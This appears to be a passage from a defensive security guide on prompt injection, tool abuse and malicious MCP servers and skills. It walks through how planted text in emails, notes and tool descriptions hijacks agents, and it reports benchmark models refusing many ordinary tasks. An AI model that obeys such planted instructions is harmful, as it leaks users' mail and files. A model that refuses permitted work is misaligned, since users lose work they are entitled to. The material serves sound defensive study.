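The sorting involves judgement too. If the handbook attack were in the database, a classifier could reasonably file it under prompt injection (how it began), excessive agency (why the assistant could send the mail) or disclosure of sensitive information (how it ended). Only the count for the chosen risk would increase.

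OWASP's experts were probably right to keep prompt injection first. It enables many other attacks, and its low count may partly reflect how hard it is to detect.

### What incident records miss

The employee in the handbook attack has no reason to check the log of tool calls, so the theft may never be recorded as an incident. If the company finds the theft, it may fix the problem quietly, because publishing the details would embarrass the company and could alarm its customers.

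Poisoning can be even harder to see. If a false passage in the retrieval store leads an employee to pay the wrong account, the company may record this as ordinary invoice fraud because the employee doesn't remember the passage. A backdoored model causes no incident until someone uses the trigger, and it may have been in service for a year by then.

Other errors make attacks look more common than they are. Vulnerability databases list software flaws, including those that researchers find and report before any criminal uses them. EchoLeak has an entry in one of these databases, and would have one whether or not anybody had used it to steal mail. Records therefore accumulate faster for techniques that many researchers study. They also accumulate faster for failures that users can see and complain about, such as wrong answers, which may help explain why misinformation scores so highly.

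OWASP's classifiers also left out 1,075 records, about 14%, that lacked detail. If victims of some attacks usually can't say what happened, those attacks will be overrepresented among the records left out.

The data is still useful despite these problems. A team should treat a reported attack as evidence that criminals find the technique worthwhile. A lack of reports is only weak evidence that they don't, unless somebody would probably have noticed an attack.

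### A ranking rule

A simple rule is to give each technique one to three points for maturity, exposure and harm, and multiply them:

| Points | Maturity | Exposure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feasible | The attacker must first get into the company's or a supplier's systems | Nuisance or a small cost |
| 2 | Demonstrated | Someone at the company must let the attack in, for example by filing a document | Damage that staff can undo |
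| 3 | Realized | Any outsider can try it, for example by email | Loss of confidential data or a large sum of money |

Multiplying the scores keeps a frightening attack from ranking highly when hardly anyone could carry it out. If two techniques tie, the one with more exposure goes first, because more people can attempt it. The maturity score comes from ATLAS, though a team with newer evidence should raise it. Exposure and harm depend on the company's system, so a team can't take those scores from a public list.

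For the company assistant, which runs on a model rented from a large vendor, six techniques might score like this:

| Technique | Maturity | Exposure | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 3 | 3: an email can start it | 3: private mail leaves the company | 27 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2 | 3: anyone can send an email | 3: it can lead to any action the assistant can take | 18 |
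| AI Agent Tool Invocation | 2 | 3: an email can start it | 2: staff can close false tickets and correct misleading mail | 12 |
| RAG Poisoning | 2 | 2: an employee must file the document | 3: a payment goes to the wrong account | 12 |
| Training Data Poisoning | 3 | 1: the attacker must reach the vendor's training data | 3: a backdoor could leak mail | 9 |
| Agentic Resource Consumption | 1 | 3: an email can start it | 1: the bill goes up | 3 |

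The team would start with exfiltration, even though it comes at the end of an attack. This matches Bargury's advice in OWASP's announcement to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Restricting where the assistant can send mail would help no matter which email, web page or passage had fooled it.

The scores are rough, so they should decide what to do first only when the gap is large, such as 27 versus 3 rather than 12 versus 9. They also change with the system. If the company began saving every email attachment to the assistant's store automatically, outsiders could poison the store without an employee's help, and RAG Poisoning would rise to 18. If the company trained its own model on support tickets, which customers write, Training Data Poisoning would rise from 9 to 27.

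### If no reports meant no attacks

If the team decides that a technique without a known real attack isn't a threat yet, it would give every technique rated below "realized" a maturity score of zero. Exfiltration would stay first with 27 points. Training Data Poisoning would keep its 9 points and move from fifth place to second, and the other four techniques would fall to zero.

RAG Poisoning therefore drops below Training Data Poisoning, although the assistant is more exposed to RAG Poisoning. The "realized" label on Training Data Poisoning shows that somebody has poisoned some AI system's training data. Doing that to this assistant would require access to a large vendor's data, whereas an outsider could poison the assistant's document store by writing a convincing supplier handbook and getting one employee to file it. A successful attack on the store could easily look like a clerical mistake,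 so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

The mistake might also lead the team to spend a month questioning the vendor about training data it can't inspect before finding out who can add files to the folder that feeds the assistant.

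## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do with its tools

In tool abuse, an attacker gets an agent to use its permitted tools for the attacker's purpose. Controls inside the model make it less likely to follow planted instructions. They add little overhead and stop many attacks, but attackers can get past them with new wording. Controls outside the model restrict what the tools will do once the model has followed a planted instruction. These can rule out whole types of attack, though the strictest ones also prevent the agent from doing much of its ordinary work.

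### How planted text becomes an action

Planted text does its harm by changing the agent's plan, as in the supplier handbook attack. NIST calls this agent hijacking. If an employee asks the company assistant to summarise today's mail, a message from an attacker may change the plan from "read, then summarise" to "read, forward, then summarise". The forwarded mail then leaves from the employee's own account.

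Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, distinguish two outcomes: the agent may call a tool the user never asked for, as with the forwarded mail, or it may make the call the user wanted but with details the attacker chose. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to send a contract to a supplier, and planted text might replace the supplier's address with another. A rule against unrequested tools would not help there, because the employee did ask the assistant to send the contract.

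The user's wording also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content the agent read determine what it should do. For example, "Deal with the supplier's email" leaves the action to be determined by the email, whereas "Tell the supplier we accept" specifies it.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-53773. Damianakis and Psounis list it among the exploits that vendors have confirmed and describe it as remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run commands on a programmer's computer. Copilot could edit project files without asking the programmer, including a settings file that controlled whether it had to ask before running a command. Text planted in something Copilot read could therefore get it to remove that requirement and run the attacker's commands. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

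A coding agent needs to edit files and run commands, so removing both tools would have made Copilot useless. The mistake was storing the approval setting where the agent could change it.

### How AgentDojo measures attacks and defences

Researchers often compare defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates four workplaces: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing the tasks and goals within each workplace gives 629 test cases. *SecOPD* (2026) lists 949 in a later version, with all of the increase in the office suite.

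In each case, the planted instruction is in something the agent reads while doing the task. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated workplace to see whether the agent transferred the money or sent the email. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the results, because an injection could fool that model too.

The two main results are the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Both are necessary because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a milder case, in which attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default prompt, but the model often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. To test its resistance properly, the researchers had to instruct it to act without asking for clarification.

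Newer models do well on AgentDojo without any added defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

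Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many newer models were trained on AgentDojo's standard attack wording. They also note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. Their own benchmark, *AgentDyn*, has 60 longer tasks, all of which require this. Each task also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a login prompt on a checkout page, so an agent that ignores all third-party instructions would fail.

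### Controls inside the model

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that a request from the user outweighs one in a web page. A company that rents its model depends on the vendor to do this. Meta SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B with this kind of training, allowed 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. Ordinary Llama allowed 11.9% on AgentDyn. This small difference may understate the benefit of the training, because ordinary Llama completed only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks, against 55% for SecAlign, and a model that struggles with the user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's too.

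Such training can have side effects. *SecOPD*, which trains models to resist attackers who adapt, examined 46 maths problems that a model solved before the training and failed afterwards. In 20 of them, the model switched to an unrelated problem in its final answer, while only four involved a real reasoning error.

Marking untrusted text is easier, because a company can do it with a rented model. In spotlighting, the program puts markers around everything that tools return, to label it as data. On AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 27.6% on GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but raised it to 14.9% on Llama 3.3. Task completion barely changed.

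Spotlighting fails because the markers are just more text to the model, and a passage's style can outweigh them, as Ye and colleagues found with role markers. Another method repeats the user's request after every tool result, which lowered GPT-4o's rate to 31.2%. Debenedetti and colleagues expect that an attacker could defeat this method by telling the model to ignore later instructions.

A detector is a separate program, usually a small model, that examines each tool result and blocks anything that looks like an injection. It can also block content the agent needs. With ProtectAI's detector, fewer than 1% of AgentDyn attacks succeeded, but no model completed more than 2% of the ordinary tasks, because it also blocked helpful instructions. Meta's PromptGuard 2 let GPT-4o do its ordinary work but still allowed 27.2% of attacks. When PromptGuard 2 finds an injection, it discards the whole tool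 result, including any information the task needs, and GPT-4o completed only 20.8% of its tasks under attack.

A better detector can block attacks while preventing fewer ordinary tasks from being completed. *CT0* (2026) tested several detectors on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. One reduced successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 13 of 32 instead of 23. Another allowed only 2 attacks while the agent completed 22 tasks. A simple search for fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, which mostly shows that unchanging attacks are easy to recognise. When Ma and colleagues let the attacker adapt, the detector PIGuard missed 28% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini, having previously stopped them all.

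The programmer Simon Willison argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1%. This is a good reason not to rely on a detector alone. A detector may still be worth running to stop crude attacks, if the company first measures how much ordinary mail it blocks.

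### Narrow permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its job requires. If the company assistant only needs to read mail, removing its ability to send mail stops every attack that depends on sending it, no matter how convincing the injection is. However, the assistant can no longer send replies for users.

A program can also narrow an agent's permissions for each task. Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted text, and the program withheld the rest. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked well because many AgentDojo tasks only require reading data, while the attacks require sending or changing something.

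In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also sufficient for the attack. An agent that needs to send email for its task, for instance, can also send the email an attacker wants. The method also assumes that the model can predict which tools it will need. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 53.3% to 8.3%, mostly because the filter had removed tools that became necessary later. In a long conversation, an attacker could also plant instructions for the agent to wait until a later request makes the tool needed for the attack available, which AgentDojo doesn't test.

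The company could set finer limits on what the assistant puts into each call, for example by letting it send mail only to colleagues and listed suppliers. Progent writes and updates such rules while the agent works. Ma and colleagues tested five defences against an adapting attacker. All five had nearly eliminated fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent still held. On AgentDyn, where agents have more tools, Progent often withheld ones they needed. Under Progent, GPT-4o completed 6.7% of the AgentDyn tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 25%.

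The company assistant has a few tools and its tasks are fairly stable, so its developers could write the rules by hand. They would have to update the rules whenever the company adds a supplier, or employees would start asking for exceptions.

### Authorization outside the agent

Permissions are much less useful if the agent can change them, as Copilot could. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine and decides whether to allow each tool call. The agent has no password or key for that machine. Each user message carries a cryptographic signature, so the gateway can verify who sent it. The gateway then checks that person's role and the details of the call, such as the recipient or file location. A planted email claiming that the finance director has approved a payment doesn't carry the director's signature, so the gateway won't treat it as a message from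 the director.

Kodathala first tested 15 models without the gateway in eight attack scenarios based on published incidents. Among the fully tested models, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any model, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds longer. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that agents made for an attacker, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Because the tests were small and run by the system's designer, they are better evidence that the mechanism works than of how often it would fail in practice.

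The gateway can't stop a hijacked assistant from misusing permissions its user already has. If an employee may email anyone, a hijacked assistant working for that employee can too, because the gateway correctly identifies the user and the call is within the user's rights. The gateway is most useful when the attacker pretends to be someone with more authority. An attacker could also combine several calls that are harmless individually.

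A more avoidable problem is leaving the agent a way around the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in command, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Anyone judging this control should ask for a list of every tool the agent can reach and check that they all go through the gateway.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) guards against changes to a tool call between approval and execution. The agent proposes a call, and a policy program approves that exact call, including the recipient, the file and its version. Only a separate program, the executor, can send mail, and it blocks any call that no longer matches the approval, for example because the agent changed the recipient.

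SecureClaw also keeps most sensitive text away from the model. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, it cut the share of successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.64%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid note that a request can match its approval and still be wrong if the policy was too broad.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network connections a running program can use. It is especially useful for coding agents, which have to run commands that nobody can list in advance. If an injection gets such an agent to run a harmful command, a sandbox without network access can stop the command from sending the programmer's passwords to an attacker.

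A sandbox has to prevent the agent from changing its own controls. One that let Copilot write anywhere in the project would not have protected the settings file, which was stored there, but it could still have limited what the attacker's commands did next.

Sandboxes make agents less convenient to use. Programmers often need to download software packages, and each connection they allow for this could also be used to send data out. Some tools run outside the sandbox, as Bolin notes of MCP tools in Codex. A sandbox would help the company assistant less, because an attacker can do most of the damage through a mail tool whose purpose is to send text outside.

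### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, combines several of these ideas. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes using two models. The planner can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a reader that has no tools. The planner can refer to "the address in the notes" without seeing the notes.

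Suppose an employee tells the assistant, "Send Bob the report he asked for in our last meeting. His address is in the meeting notes." With CaMeL, this happens:

1. The planner reads the request and writes a short program: fetch the notes, find the report's name, find Bob's address, fetch the report and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
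3. The reader extracts the name and the address from the notes. The program can require a particular format, so that the reader has to return an email address and not a paragraph of instructions.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. The address keeps a label showing that it came from the notes.
5. Before the interpreter sends the mail, a policy checks the labels. The policy might require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source, for example. If the check fails, CaMeL can refuse or ask the employee.

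Suppose an attacker has written in the notes that AI systems should forward the price list as well. This may mislead the reader, but the reader can't send anything and the planner's program has no step for forwarding a price list, so the attack fails however persuasive the wording is.

The attacker could instead replace Bob's address. The plan would stay the same, so using two separate models would not stop the report from going to the attacker. The CaMeL paper identifies this weakness in Willison's proposal, and CaMeL adds the labels and policies to fix it. The policy blocks the email because the address came from the notes.

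The policy would also block sending to Bob's real address, because that came from the notes too. The employee would have to confirm the address, or the company would need a trusted address book. Much of the downside of CaMeL's security comes from cases like this, where a legitimate task depends on untrusted data.

### Attacks that CaMeL leaves open

An attacker who can't change where the report goes may still be able to change which report is sent. Planted text could make the reader return the name of last year's report, and if Bob is allowed to read both, a policy on recipients and readers won't block it. Debenedetti and colleagues raised a similar problem for isolated designs in general, giving the example of a hotel listing written to make a model recommend it. In such cases, the agent takes the kind of action the user asked for but uses a false answer.

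The planner also trusts the entire request, so if the employee pastes in a supplier's email, any instruction in that email reaches the planner. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this as a gap in the design, along with manipulated output and leaks through side channels.

Some requests inherently give untrusted data control over the agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With the policies switched off, text planted in the file could trigger any of those tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues also note that whenever a plan contains alternatives, untrusted data may determine which one runs. CaMeL guarantees only that the planner wrote every alternative beforehand.

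The labels can also miss things. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal whether a bank balance is high by skipping a step, because CaMeL updates labels only for steps that run. They also found that untrusted text could count as trusted after being inserted into a longer piece of text. Both are faults in how CaMeL tracks data and don't affect the basic idea of planning first.

An attack can also pass from one agent to another, even when each has its own protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents separate copies of CaMeL, without additional policies. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a third agent send a summary on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. It didn't change the coordinator's plan, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent. That agent's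 planner treated the whole message as a trusted request, including the text that came from the database, and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents in separate fields. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, and never with the fix. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate copies passed between agents by the route that the fix blocks.

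CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every ticket the assistant opens must eventually be closed". In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) add a check of the whole plan before it runs. In a test with seven unsafe plans, their addition caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This difference was expected, because the researchers designed most of the plans to break rules that CaMeL can't express. The result still shows why a team should write down any rules about the order of actions separately.

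### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Li and colleagues describe CaMeL's published AgentDojo results as near-zero attack success with high task completion. Later tests by other researchers confirm the security but find a higher cost:

| Test of CaMeL | Model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all four workplaces | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 49 of 97 | Nikolaou and colleagues |
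| AgentDojo banking, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 | Garby and colleagues |
| AgentDojo banking, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 | Garby and colleagues |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | Li and colleagues |

In the banking tests, having the agent plan first stopped nearly every attack even without policies. Adding the policies stopped the rest but reduced task completion from 67% to 38%. These percentages are rough because the 48 runs were only 16 tasks run three times each. A second model, MiMo-v2.5, also completed 18 of 48 runs with the policies on.

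Better models should recover some of the lost tasks. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, 22 of the 97 tasks failed both with and without the extra plan check, because the planner's program didn't do what the user wanted. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL generally reduced task completion less for the strongest models. But a better planner can't recover all the lost tasks, because it still has to commit to a plan before it knows what the data contains. All of AgentDyn's tasks require new decisions along the way, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four main models.

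Garby and colleagues built an alternative, Randori, in which the planner can approve a specific use of untrusted data in advance. For example, it could approve an address from the notes as a recipient before anything in the notes can influence that decision. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attempted attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Software that tracks where data came from can't detect that such a payment is fraudulent.

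CaMeL therefore suits requests whose steps are clear from the start, such as sending a named report to a known colleague. It is a poor fit for open requests such as "deal with the supplier's email", and Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed most often on requests of this kind. The company could use a fixed plan for anything that sends mail and give a more flexible agent read-only tools. An employee would then have to start each outgoing action with a separate request.

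### When to ask a person

Human approval can catch mistakes that a general rule would allow. An employee asked to approve sending a report to Bob may know that he left the company last week, or that he asked for a different report. But approval only works if the employee pays attention and can see what the agent is about to do, and if the agent can't switch off the approval screen.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how frequent approval requests can lead people to approve everything. An attacker could time a harmful action for a busy period. The researchers produced their list of threats with the help of generative AI and had an expert review it. They did not measure how often approval fails in these ways.

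Willison raises the same concern about CaMeL, whose designers also acknowledge it. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. This is only one case and didn't involve an agent, but it shows that even security experts can be inattentive.

Suppose 200 employees each approve ten actions a day, and one attack a month reaches an approval screen. With 20 working days in a month, only one request in 40,000 would be harmful, so employees would have little reason to keep reading them carefully.

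Even an attentive employee can approve the wrong thing if the screen leaves out the details. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a button labelled "Update customer record" that makes direct changes to a live database. In another example, "Schedule follow-up emails" covers five tools, one of which searches 50,000 customer records. When several agents work together, each screen may show only one agent's part. These examples are hypothetical too, but a team can check its own screens for the same fault in an afternoon.

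The company should therefore ask for approval rarely, and mainly for actions that staff can't undo. For Bob's report, the screen should show the full email address and the actual attachment, taken from the tool call itself. The model's own description isn't enough, because a hijacked model could write "Send report to Bob" above an attacker's address. The approval should apply only to that exact request, as in SecureClaw. If nobody answers, the program should refuse the request. Otherwise, as Nguyen and colleagues describe, an attacker could submit a request on Friday evening and let it run automatically before anyone returns.

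A team that wants to count approval as a control can test it by occasionally inserting a harmless request with a wrong recipient and recording how many of its employees approve it. If most do, the approval screen adds work but stops little, and restricting the mail tool would protect the company more.

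## Vetting the tools themselves

Restricting how an agent uses its tools only works if the tools do only what the agent asks. The malicious MCP server postmark-mcp, which Koi reported in September 2025, delivered each email correctly but also blind-copied its developer. A policy that checked recipients before each call would have approved these emails, because the tool added the extra address afterwards.

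Attackers can get a bad tool into an agent by hiding instructions in the tool's description, changing the tool after someone has approved it, or publishing a malicious package or skill in a marketplace. A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts for it to run. Many attacks combine these routes, and each route defeats different controls.

### Instructions in a tool's description

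Whoever runs an MCP server writes the description that the model uses to choose a tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP, points out that this description is free text. The protocol doesn't check it, and most monitoring systems don't display it. Each of the tool's arguments can also have a description, which gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction.

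Willison discusses the example of a tool that adds two numbers and has an extra argument for a "sidenote". The tool's description contains instructions for the model to read a private file, put its contents in that argument and not mention this to the user. The tool sends the file to the attacker and returns the correct sum.

The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so a malicious tool's description can also change how the model uses other tools, even if the malicious tool never runs.

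### Why approving a tool once is not enough

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack of this kind. The company's researchers connected an agent to a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a server of their own that offered a random fact of the day. The attack went like this:

1. When the fact server first started, its tool had a harmless description, which the user approved.
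2. The second time it started, it supplied a new description with instructions about the WhatsApp tool. The agent's program didn't tell the user about the change.
3. When the user next sent a WhatsApp message, the model replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and added the user's chat history to the message.
4. The program asked the user to confirm. The dialog showed a phone number and a short greeting, with the stolen text out of sight beyond the right-hand edge.

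The agent never called the fact tool, so a sandbox around the attacker's server would not have helped. The user had approved one description, but the program treated this as approval of any description the server supplied later.

Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks and did not report how often this one worked. In a second experiment, the researchers put the instructions in a WhatsApp message, without using the malicious server. They still got the user's contacts, but found the attack slightly harder. They suggest that models may give tool descriptions more authority than tool outputs. If so, descriptions need especially careful review.

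Someone has since tried a similar trick on real projects. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that offered to format and summarise text. After three tool calls, it replaced its descriptions with instructions to look for passwords and keys and conceal the search. A reviewer who made only one or two test calls would have seen nothing wrong. In August 2026, one GitHub account proposed 23 changes to other people's projects within 74 minutes, most of which would have connected the project to this server. None had been merged when Fogel's team checked, so the campaign may have had no victims.

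The change can also come from inside a company. In an attack scenario from Microsoft (2026), a developer edits the description of an approved tool so that the agent attaches a summary of 30 unpaid invoices to its next call. If the company doesn't require approval for new descriptions, the edit takes effect immediately. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change.

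### Malicious packages

The developer of postmark-mcp copied genuine code from Postmark, an email service, and published it under the same name on npm, a public software registry. The first 15 versions were clean. Version 1.0.16 added a line that copied users' mail, so a company that had reviewed an earlier version could still have exposed its mail by updating.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that 20% were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it.

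A well-known publisher can also distribute a tampered tool. In July 2025, an attacker added code to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the code contained instructions for the assistant to wipe users' computers. Fortune (2025) reported that the tampered version passed Amazon's verification and was publicly available for two days.

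AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that an access token with overly broad permissions let the attacker change the extension's public source code. Amazon's release process then automatically included the change in version 1.84.0. The attacker claimed that Amazon had handed over administrator credentials after a simple request to change the code, but AWS's bulletin does not confirm this.

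The code did no known damage. According to INCIBE's public vulnerability record *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), it ran when someone opened the extension, but a syntax error stopped it from reaching the assistant's command-line program. Amazon said that no customer resources were affected. The compromise of an official release is confirmed, and the attacker's mistake seems to have prevented harm.

### OpenClaw and its marketplace

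In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published four investigations of the OpenClaw agent:

| Case | What researchers found | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control interfaces | Hundreds were open to the internet | Credentials for connected services, and full control inside the agent's container |
| Poisoned skill | A test skill in the marketplace contained a hidden prompt | The user's computer, where it could run code |
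| One-click attack | A malicious link could change the agent's settings | The host computer, outside the sandbox |
| Web-page injection | Text on a page could imitate the agent's control markers | Lasting remote control, through instructions added to future prompts |

Security researchers found or demonstrated all four, and MITRE's summary does not mention any use by criminals. In the first case, though, the researcher did reach real credentials.

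Vetting could solve only the problem of the poisoned skill. The other cases require closing the exposed interfaces, fixing the software and limiting what the agent can do. The researchers also exploited flaws in the marketplace to make their skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a skill is safe.

Criminals have published malicious skills too. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, between February and May 2026. ClawHub had added automated scanning after earlier attacks, but it had not blocked these five. One skill had a file that began with a malicious command followed by 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files.

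Another skill offered financial advice but downloaded its list of recommended products from the publisher's website every time someone used it. The publisher could change the advice without updating the skill, so checking for new versions would not have revealed the change. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

### What marketplace skills can do

A skill can be dangerous even if its author means no harm. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. It measured what each skill could do separately from whether it appeared malicious.

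For the static analysis, a language model read every file in each skill, and ordinary software searched for warning signs such as invisible characters and embedded passwords. The researchers also checked the software each skill relied on. For the runtime analysis, an agent ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox that recorded programs, tool calls and network connections. In most cases, a model from a different vendor then evaluated the record.

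| Finding | Skills | Share of 6,309 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one elevated capability, such as running commands or reading files | 4,431 | 70% |
| High or critical exposure, based on how much the skill could reach | 1,621 | 26% |
| Access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out | 628 | 10% |
| Malicious or suspicious | 338 | 5% |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of malicious intent. A skill that uploads reports, for example, may need to read files, use a password and connect to the internet. An attacker who hijacked the agent could use the same capabilities to steal data, so a marketplace that screens only for malware would miss most of the skills that need closer review.

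The two kinds of analysis together flagged 336 skills as malicious, but both flagged only 11 of them. A single run exercises only a small part of a skill, and while about half of the skills could run commands, only 8% were seen doing so. The runtime figures are also hard to interpret because the agent ran commands even without the skill in a smaller set of control runs.

Human reviewers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills from the 5,971 labelled benign and found no missed threats. Given the sample size, up to about 2.1% of the 5,971, or roughly 125 skills, could still be malicious. The researchers had not finished reviewing the 338 flagged skills, so some of those may be false alarms.

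Pandey and colleagues excluded both the most popular skills and the unused ones, so these percentages don't describe either marketplace as a whole. No outsider has evaluated the scanner, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The scanner's exact counts are uncertain, but the gap between 70% and 5% is large enough that the main conclusion probably holds.

### Which controls would have worked

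The table compares five controls against three of the attacks. The comparisons are judgements based on how each attack worked, since nobody has tested the controls on all three.

| Control | WhatsApp demonstration | postmark-mcp | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a reviewed version | No, the change was already in the code | Yes, before 1.0.16 | Yes, before 1.84.0 |
| Check the publisher's signature | No | Only if the company required Postmark's own signature | No |
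| Review the description at installation | No, it was harmless then | No | No |
| Require approval for a new description | Yes | No | No |
| Keep the tool away from sensitive tools and data | Yes | No, the tool needed to handle mail | Partly, by limiting what the assistant could delete |

Keeping to a reviewed version is called pinning. The team records the exact version and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. It has to do the same for the packages the tool depends on. Pandey and colleagues found that 99% of the skills that declared such dependencies had at least one without a fixed version.

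Pinning can also keep a company on a dangerous version. Anyone who had pinned Amazon Q to 1.84.0 needed to move to 1.85.0, so the team must be able to approve urgent fixes quickly. A company can't pin a tool that runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor can change the code at any time.

A digital signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the files were safe when they were signed. The attacker in the Amazon case changed the code before the release, so a signature on that release would have covered the malicious code too. The developer of postmark-mcp could also have validly signed version 1.0.16 with his own key.

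Signatures still help against impersonation if the company checks whose key made them. Shen and colleagues note that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity or show that their contents are unchanged. They recommend signing tool descriptions as well as packages.

Reviewers should read the descriptions exactly as the model receives them, including those of individual arguments. Fogel recommends that the agent's program save a fingerprint of each tool's definition and require new approval if the definition later changes. This would have caught the WhatsApp attack, but not postmark-mcp, where the change was in the code. The approval screen should show the old and new text side by side, so reviewers don't have to spot an altered sentence from memory.

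A permission manifest is a list of what a tool may do. The skill format's version is weak because listing a tool lets the agent use it without asking the user, and unlisted tools remain available. Only 13% of the skills with readable metadata listed anything, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The format also has no way to declare access to passwords. A company should therefore write its own manifest and enforce it with permissions outside the agent.

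Isolation between servers has to include the text the model reads. Running each server in its own sandbox would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the same model would still have read both tool descriptions. The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a public weather tool isn't mixed with tools for health records. The company could give untrusted tools to a second agent that has no access to mail or private documents, but that agent's answers would still be untrusted text if the main assistant read them.

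*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of a tool that a sandbox does not cover. It models an OpenClaw agent that answers customers' emails. A sandbox without network access did not lower the paper's risk rating for a customer data leak, because the agent could still send messages.

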